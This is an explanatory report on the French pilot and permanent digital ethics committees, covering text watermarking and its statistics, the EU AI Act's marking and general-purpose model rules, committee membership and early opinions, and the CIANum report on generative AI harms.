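The committee considered it a major ethical problem that readers cannot tell machine text from human text. Its most concrete proposal was that the law should require designers to put a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, into generated text. Grinbaum, one of the rapporteurs, had argued for watermarks nine months earlier with Laurynas Adomaitis in *The Ethical Need for Watermarks in Machine-Generated Language* (2022).

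The opinion cites a watermarking scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes one token at a time, scoring every candidate before it chooses. Before each choice, the watermarking software uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens, then slightly raises the scores of the favoured ones. The model then picks a favoured token more often than it otherwise would when several tokens would fit, but it usually still picks the right token when only one fits.

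A detector with the same key can reconstruct each division and count the favoured tokens. A human writer, who knows nothing of the key, should use them about as often as chance predicts. If a text has T tokens, the favoured share of the vocabulary is γ, and the detector finds G favoured tokens, the test is:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The result, z, is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the number expected by chance. If half the vocabulary is favoured at each step, a text of 200 tokens would contain an average of 100 favoured tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the detector finds 140, z is 40 divided by 7.1, or about 5.7. A count that high would occur by chance in roughly one in a hundred million texts.

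The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the length of the text. If a text of only 50 tokens has the same 70% share of favoured tokens, z falls to 2.8, a value that about one text in 400 would exceed by chance. A teacher should not accuse a pupil on that basis. Editing also weakens the signal. If someone rewrites the second half of the 200-token text, the share of favoured tokens in that half returns to the chance level, the expected number in the whole text drops to 120, and z is again 2.8.

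The committee wanted the watermark to be robust, so that it survives attempts to erase it, and interoperable, so that any verification software can read it, whichever company's model wrote the text. It admitted that these qualities are hard to reconcile, because the detector needs the key and must divide the text into the same tokens as the generator. Companies could share a key, but anyone who obtained it could replace the favoured words, or use enough of them to make a human text look machine-made. If each company keeps its key secret, readers depend on that company to check a text. The committee left this problem to researchers.

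The opinion did not mention that its support for open models makes watermarking harder. In a scheme like Kirchenbauer's, the software that selects the words adds the watermark, so people who run an open model on their own computers can switch the watermark off.

### Compulsory marking in 2026

The committee was right that watermarking needed a legal obligation. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI dropped its own plan in 2024 after a survey in which almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added a watermark. If only one company watermarks its text, it risks losing customers to competitors.

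The AI Act now removes much of that disadvantage. Article 50 requires providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. Their methods must be robust and interoperable, among other qualities, as far as technically feasible. The law therefore includes both of the committee's criteria but does not resolve the conflict between them.

The marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had a transition period that apparently ended on 2 December 2026, the date that BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gave for the duty. In June 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes how to comply. It had about 190 signatories by the end of July. Search Engine Journal reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the part for providers.

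Some critics feared that watermarks would make AI writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). After discussions with major providers, the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

The technique has also improved since the opinion. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Kirchenbauer's scheme raises the scores of certain words, whereas this one changes only the source of randomness used to choose between plausible words, replacing an ordinary random number generator with a secret key and the preceding few words. DeepMind tested its watermark on part of its Gemini traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' ratings.

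Even so, the new watermarks fall short of what the committee wanted. Anthropic's key detects only text from its own model, Claude, so a negative result does not show that a human wrote the text. A teacher would have to check with every provider. The watermark also carries no information about the user, so it could help show that Claude was used in a fraud but not who committed it.

The watermark also can't separate text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own drafts could end up with an AI signature on them. According to Anthropic, light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's words to detect reliably, but a translation carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word. A pupil who wrote an essay in Portuguese and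 had Claude translate it into French would therefore hand in text marked as AI-generated. A pupil who wanted to cheat could have a model without a watermark rewrite Claude's text. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka noted that this would remove the mark, though it might make the text worse.

### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

The committee's other major legal proposal was to treat all generative AI systems, and all foundation models on the market, as "high-risk" under the AI Act. It made an exception for open models under a non-commercial licence, though their designers would still have duties of transparency and evaluation.

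High-risk status normally depends on what a system is for. The examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. A foundation model has no single purpose, and in June 2023 the European Parliament had proposed specific obligations for such models. The committee had good reason to want obligations at this level, because one model's defects can spread to thousands of applications built by companies that cannot inspect its training. But its proposal to class every generative system as high-risk went too far by its own reasoning, since it had written that a model's lack of understanding may not matter in a poem but could be disastrous in a critical decision.

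The French government, which had requested the opinion, took the opposite position. In November 2023, while Barrot was still minister, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for foundation models and proposing codes of conduct instead.

The final law took a middle course, with separate rules for "general-purpose AI models". Providers must document their models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of such models must also run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The committee had wanted full test results published on release, but the law does not require these providers to do so. It also exempts open models below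 the systemic-risk level from some documentation and imposes no general duty to evaluate them.

These rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The July 2026 amendment did not postpone them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it delayed the high-risk obligations for many systems and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role. Uuk reported that high-risk systems now have until December 2027 or August 2028 to comply, depending on their type. If legislators had followed the committee and put foundation models in the high-risk class, the delay might have covered them too.

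The marking duty and the rules on models are difficult to credit to the opinion, because the Parliament had adopted its amendments on foundation models before the committee voted, and researchers elsewhere were already proposing watermarks. The opinion came out in time for the final negotiations, but only in French. The English translation dates from July 2024, after the EU had adopted the law, and opens with a translator's note that the final text sometimes differs from the one the committee had discussed.

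## From pilot to permanent committee (2024 to 2026)

At the CCNE's fortieth anniversary in March 2023, President Emmanuel Macron announced that he wanted the pilot committee's work to continue permanently. Officials already had a design for a permanent committee. The OECD's *National Consultative Committee on Digital Ethics and AI*, a database entry last updated in April 2023, describes a body under the prime minister with 22 qualified members, who would have to include a philosopher, a lawyer, a sociologist and an economist. The entry gives 2022 as the starting date, but the government did not create the National Advisory Committee on Digital Ethics (Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique, CCNEN) until 23 May 2024, when it issued Decree 2024-463. By then it had dropped AI from the name and no longer reserved places for particular disciplines.

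### Fifteen months without members

The decree ended the pilot, but the new committee had no president or members. Macron appointed Claude Kirchner president nine months later, on 25 February 2025, and the committee announced it the next day. Prime Minister François Bayrou named the members on 4 September 2025, more than fifteen months after the decree.

In between, the CCNEN could not do its main job of issuing opinions, because it had no assembly to debate and adopt them. Former pilot members kept some activity going. The CCNE and CCNEN had a joint working group on brain-computer interfaces from June 2024, in which former pilot members presumably stood in for the CCNEN members the government had yet to appoint. In November, the CCNE held a conference on digital ethics in Paris in the name of both committees. Kirchner, now honorary director of the pilot, attended a meeting of European ethics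 councils in Greece in December.

Because of the delay, the digital ethics committee had no president until two weeks after France hosted an international AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The AI Act's first bans and its rules for general-purpose models also began to apply before the committee had its members. In its activity report, the CCNE admitted that the new committee was far behind schedule and called the matter urgent.

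Political instability probably explains part of the delay. Macron dissolved the National Assembly seventeen days after the decree, and Bayrou was the third prime minister to hold office since the committee's creation. He signed the appointments four days before losing a confidence vote. But instability can't be the whole explanation, because his government appointed members of the CCNE in May 2025, as the Journal officiel's *Décret du 14 mai 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national d’éthique* (2025) records.

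### What the decree provides

Like the pilot committee, the CCNEN has only an advisory role. Its task is to give opinions on the ethical questions that digital science, technology and innovation raise, and on their social, economic, environmental and educational effects. It can also publish reference documents, organise public debates and work with similar bodies abroad.

The president of the Republic, the prime minister, other members of the government and the presidents of both houses of Parliament can ask the committee for an opinion, according to *L’éthique numérique*, a French textbook published by Ellipses. Universities, public bodies and recognised charitable foundations can also do so if they have a link with research or digital technology. Members of the public can send in questions, which the committee can choose to take up but does not have to answer. It can also take up questions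 of its own.

The committee has twenty members besides its president, with equal numbers of men and women. All serve unpaid for three years, renewable once. The founding press release, *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (CCNE du Numérique, 2024), sets out how the seats are divided. Ministers propose seven members, scientific institutions six, and related public bodies three. Two more are proposed to represent civil society, and the last two are judges from France's highest administrative and civil courts.

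The committee formally sits alongside the prime minister's office, but the economy ministry handles its appointments. The minister for the economy and digital sovereignty submitted the list of members to Bayrou, and the junior minister for AI and digital affairs, Clara Chappaz, countersigned it. The health ministry handles appointments to the CCNE in the same way. This arrangement puts the digital ethics committee close to the officials responsible for helping French technology companies grow.

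The CCNEN's announcement of Kirchner's appointment likewise presented ethics as a source of French influence and argued that ethics, competitiveness and innovation reinforce one another. Sometimes they do, since customers may prefer a product they trust. But the pilot committee had recommended compulsory watermarks, and a company could lose customers if it were the only one to adopt them. An ethics committee is most useful in such cases, where the right choice costs money, and it would be a mistake to assume they don't arise.

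### Permanent for five years

The CCNEN is less permanent than its supporters had hoped. According to the CCNE's activity report, the decree created the committee for five years, so it will lapse in May 2029 unless a government renews it. It lacked its full membership for more than a quarter of that period. A member appointed in September 2025 who served two full terms would stay until 2031, two years after the committee's current mandate ends.

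The CCNE has a firmer legal basis. It too began with a decree, in February 1983, but Parliament later wrote its mission into the public health code, as AP-HP's *Le Comité consultatif national d’éthique* (2002) explains. The government would therefore need a new law to abolish it or change its mission, whereas it could abolish the CCNEN by decree or let it lapse.

The law also gives the CCNE closer ties to Parliament. One deputy and one senator sit among its 45 members under the public health code, which French Business Law's *Article L1412-2* reproduces. The CCNEN has no seats for parliamentarians, although the pilot had included a deputy. Ministers propose about a third of each committee's members, seven of twenty at the CCNEN and fifteen of 45 at the CCNE, so the government does not have an unusually large say in who joins the CCNEN. The president of the Republic chooses five more members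 of the CCNE.

The CCNE has a place in the code but not the status of a regulator. *Autorités administratives indépendantes et libertés. Actualités de l’année 2024*, by Debaets, Palma-Amalric and colleagues, notes that the CCNE is missing from the list of independent authorities that Parliament drew up in 2017. The code nevertheless calls it an independent institution. The CCNEN's independence rests on a decree and on the conduct of its members.

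### The relation to the CCNE

The decree made the CCNEN a separate body from the CCNE, although some accounts describe it as working under the CCNE's aegis, as the pilot did. In its May 2024 statement, *Le C.C.N.E. se félicite...* (CCNE, 2024), the CCNE refers to two entities and promises the new one administrative, technical and logistical support. Debaets and colleagues also read the decree as creating a separate body. The CCNE manages the CCNEN's administration and money, and the two can meet as a single assembly when both presidents want to discuss a shared subject. This arrangement does not let the CCNE approve or block the CCNEN's opinions.

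The CCNEN and the CCNE are still close in practice. The CCNEN issues its press releases through the CCNE's website and press office, and the CCNE's president proposes one of the CCNEN's members. The relationship has also rested on Kirchner and Jean-François Delfraissy, who has led the CCNE since January 2017 and worked with Kirchner throughout the pilot.

That partnership is about to end. On 4 December 2026 Macron proposed Hervé Chneiweiss, a neurobiologist, as the CCNE's next president, according to the Élysée's *Proposition de nomination d’Hervé Chneiweiss comme président* (2026). Before he can take the post, a committee in each house of Parliament must vote on the choice, and together they can block it if three-fifths of all votes cast are against. The announcement of Kirchner's appointment mentions no such vote. If Parliament accepts Chneiweiss, he and Kirchner will decide whether their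 committees keep writing opinions together.

### Who stayed and who joined

Six of the pilot's members joined the new committee, according to the Journal officiel's *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national d’éthique* (2025). With Kirchner, they fill a third of the committee's 21 places.

| Proposed or appointed by | Members | From the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | Raja Chatila, Éric Germain, Alexei Grinbaum, Sylvie Joseph, Brigitte Seroussi, Catherine Tessier, Célia Zolynski | Chatila, Germain, Grinbaum, Tessier, Zolynski |
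| Scientific institutions | Francis Bach, Annabelle Collin, Nicolas Curien, Ons Jelassi, Yassine Lakhnech, Mireille Régnier | None |
| The CCNE, the data protection authority (CNIL) and the national digital council | Emmanuel Didier, Fabien Tarissan, Serena Villata | Villata |
| The Economic, Social and Environmental Council and the Defender of Rights (France's ombudsman) | Marianne Tordeux-Bitker, Yannick Meneceur | None |
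| The two high courts | Jean-Luc Sauron, Sandrine Zientara | None |

Ministers provided most of the continuity, since five of their seven choices came from the pilot. Some of these choices were an odd match for the ministry. The education minister proposed Chatila, a roboticist, and the interior minister proposed Germain, a historian and anthropologist of religion. This suggests that the ministers divided up an agreed list instead of each looking for a specialist, though other explanations are possible. Laurence Devillers, a lead drafter of both AI opinions, did not return.

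The fourteen newcomers fill some of the pilot's gaps. The CCNEN's *Le Comité consultatif national d’éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025) describes Didier as a sociologist, and Joseph belongs to a working group on AI at the CFDT, one of France's largest trade unions. Bach is a leading researcher in machine learning. But the committee still has no psychologist or psychiatrist, and the two civil society seats went to the public affairs director of a mutual insurer and a judge, neither of whom represents an association of users, parents or patients.

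### Was France first?

Both press releases of May 2024 made the doubtful claim that France was the first nation to have such a committee. Singapore had set up an advisory council on the ethical use of AI and data in 2018, and Denmark a national Data Ethics Council in 2019. The CCNE's activity report also mentions contacts with digital ethics committees in Québec and Japan.

France could defend a narrower version of the claim. The CCNEN covers every digital technology and follows the model of a national bioethics committee, a combination that may well have been new in 2024. Germany's 2017 commission on automated driving was temporary and had a single subject, while the Danish council's name and work centre on data. But the CCNEN's five-year mandate weakens the contrast with temporary commissions.

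### The first texts

The committee published its first substantial text on 23 February 2026, five months after its members were appointed. *Les jeunes face aux réseaux sociaux numériques* (CCNE et CCNEN, 2026) is a three-page joint declaration on young people and social networks. It cites a study by the media regulator in which more than four in five people aged 11 to 17 used a large online platform every day. Nearly half of children started using social networks before they were 13.

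The two committees blamed the way companies design their algorithms to maximise engagement. They wanted protective settings by default for young users, and simple controls that let everyone adjust what a platform recommends. They thought designers alone should bear this responsibility, not users or parents. They extended the criticism to generative AI and "AI companions". Their position improved on the pilot's 2021 opinion, which had recommended no limit on rewarding engagement.

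The declaration was less helpful on the decision French politicians faced, which was whether to set a minimum age for social networks. The committees stressed how hard it is to balance protection with a young person's growing independence, but neither supported nor opposed a ban. Their remark that the brain is not fully mature before 30 doesn't help to choose an age, since nobody proposes a minimum that high. Germany's ethics council, by contrast, rejected a general ban for minors, according to Atlantico's *Majorité numérique* (2026), which presented the opinion as a challenge to the French bill.

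The committee issued its first numbered opinion on 7 April 2026, again with the CCNE. It concerns brain-computer interfaces and other digital neurotechnologies, which record, analyse or alter the activity of the nervous system. The opinion is number 150 for the CCNE and 010 for the CCNEN, which continued the numbering from the pilot's nine opinions even though it is legally a new body. The rapporteurs were Tessier and the CCNE's Jean-Antoine Girault, a neurologist.

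The press release, *Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques* (CCNE et CCNEN, 2026), accepts that such devices may help some people with neurological diseases or disabilities. Companies also hope to use them at work, in education and in leisure, where the committees considered the benefits uncertain and the risks poorly documented. Their main recommendations were to:

- ban invasive devices, such as brain implants, except for medical purposes;
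- treat neural data as sensitive personal data under the EU's data protection law, and require explicit, informed consent for its use;
- prevent discrimination based on neural data, especially at work;
- give children and adolescents specific protection;
- strengthen the safety and cybersecurity of devices, and regulate non-medical uses strictly.

These recommendations are firmer than most of the pilot's. An inspector can check whether a company has implanted a device in a healthy person much more easily than whether a chatbot resembles a human too closely. The classification of neural data matters because EU law already protects health data, but a company selling a headset for games or relaxation might argue that its recordings are not about health. Consent is the weaker part of the proposal, because an employee whose manager asks them to wear a headset that measures attention may not feel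 free to refuse. Protecting such employees would depend largely on the rule against discrimination.

The opinion also has a route into law that the pilot's chatbot opinions lacked. The committees asked for neurotechnology to be on the agenda of the CCNE's public debates on the next bioethics law. Working with the CCNE offers this advantage only for subjects connected with medicine or biology.

The joint opinion appears to be the CCNEN's latest as of early December 2026. If so, the committee has not yet adopted an opinion of its own. Its published programme includes digital technology in the courts, decisions by algorithms, remote work and cybersecurity.

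### A second council

On 20 February 2026, Anne Le Hénanff, the junior minister for AI and digital affairs, asked the Council for AI and Digital Affairs (Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, CIANum), rather than the CCNEN, for advice on generative AI. Jean-Noël Barrot, one of her predecessors, had asked the pilot committee about the same technology exactly three years earlier. CIANum formed a commission on generative AI and vulnerability in response to Le Hénanff's request.

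The CIANum, which began work under that name in 2025, succeeded the national digital council. The government had created that council by decree in 2011, with eighteen members from different parts of the digital industry, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 108726*. In the CNRS's *IA : tous vulnérables* (2026), Serena Villata described the CIANum's purpose as informing public debate about digital technology, particularly AI. The CCNEN's mandate is ethical, but the two bodies' mandates overlap almost completely on AI's effect on people.

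The two bodies also share members. Villata, a former member of the pilot committee, sits on both and chaired the commission with the psychiatry professors Amine Benyamina and Raphaël Gaillard. Célia Zolynski was also one of the commission's nine members. The report is nevertheless the CIANum's work, not an opinion of the CCNEN. Gènéthique's *Rapport de la commission « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026) reported that the commission presented it to Macron on 10 November 2026.

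The commission was well equipped for its subject. Besides the two psychiatrists, its members included a neuropsychologist, a founder of an organisation that investigates algorithms and the director of a charity working on digital exclusion. It held 55 hearings, including with child protection groups, whereas the pilot had heard seven people for its 2023 opinion. The commission completed its work in less than nine months.

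The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *Protéger sans empêcher* finds that generative AI can harm individual users, for example when a flattering, human-like companion makes them emotionally dependent or when someone makes a sexual deepfake of them. It also finds that these harms can spread to society. The commission was especially worried about elections, since 16% of French people had used generative AI to help decide their vote in the last municipal elections. Finally, the paper finds that companies may start to earn money from human thinking, as they already do from attention.

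Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The council cites MIT researchers for the claim that using chatbots for writing reduces "cognitive amplitude" by 55%. The figure apparently comes from a 2025 experiment in which 54 people wrote essays while electrodes recorded their brain activity. On one measure, connections between brain regions were up to 55% weaker in those who used a chatbot. This doesn't mean that they lost half their ability to think, or that the effect lasts.

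The commission based its 18 recommendations on the principle that users and their families should not bear the burden of protection. The same principle had appeared in the joint declaration on social networks in February. According to the CNRS, the commission also wanted developers to remove emotional bias from their systems. This goes further than the pilot committee's 2021 advice, which allowed simulated empathy as far as a chatbot's purpose required, so a company selling an AI companion could have said that empathy was its purpose.

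The argument over how many such bodies France needs predates both bodies. In 2014 the Council of State proposed giving the CNIL or the national digital council a permanent role in leading public deliberation on digital ethics, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 64072*. Parliament gave the CNIL that role in 2016, and the CNIL still performs it. The CNIL's *Évènement air 2026* (2026) announced a public debate on digital ethics and elections for 16 November 2026, six days after the CIANum had delivered a report on much the same subject.

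The case for a separate ethics committee is that digital technology raises many questions that have little to do with personal data, and that a regulator may find it awkward to criticise rules it has to enforce. Drawing on the pilot's experience, the CCNE also argued in its activity report that digital technology deserves its own ethical reflection, linked to the CCNE's. These are good reasons for the CCNEN, but they do not explain why France also needs the CIANum to study the ethics of chatbots. A minister who can choose between several advisers can pick the one most likely to give a convenient answer. There is no evidence that Le Hénanff did so, and she may have wanted the psychiatrists whom the CCNEN lacked. But the CCNEN could have heard psychiatrists or invited them into a working group, and neither its February declaration nor the announcement of its April opinion mentions a request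 from the government.
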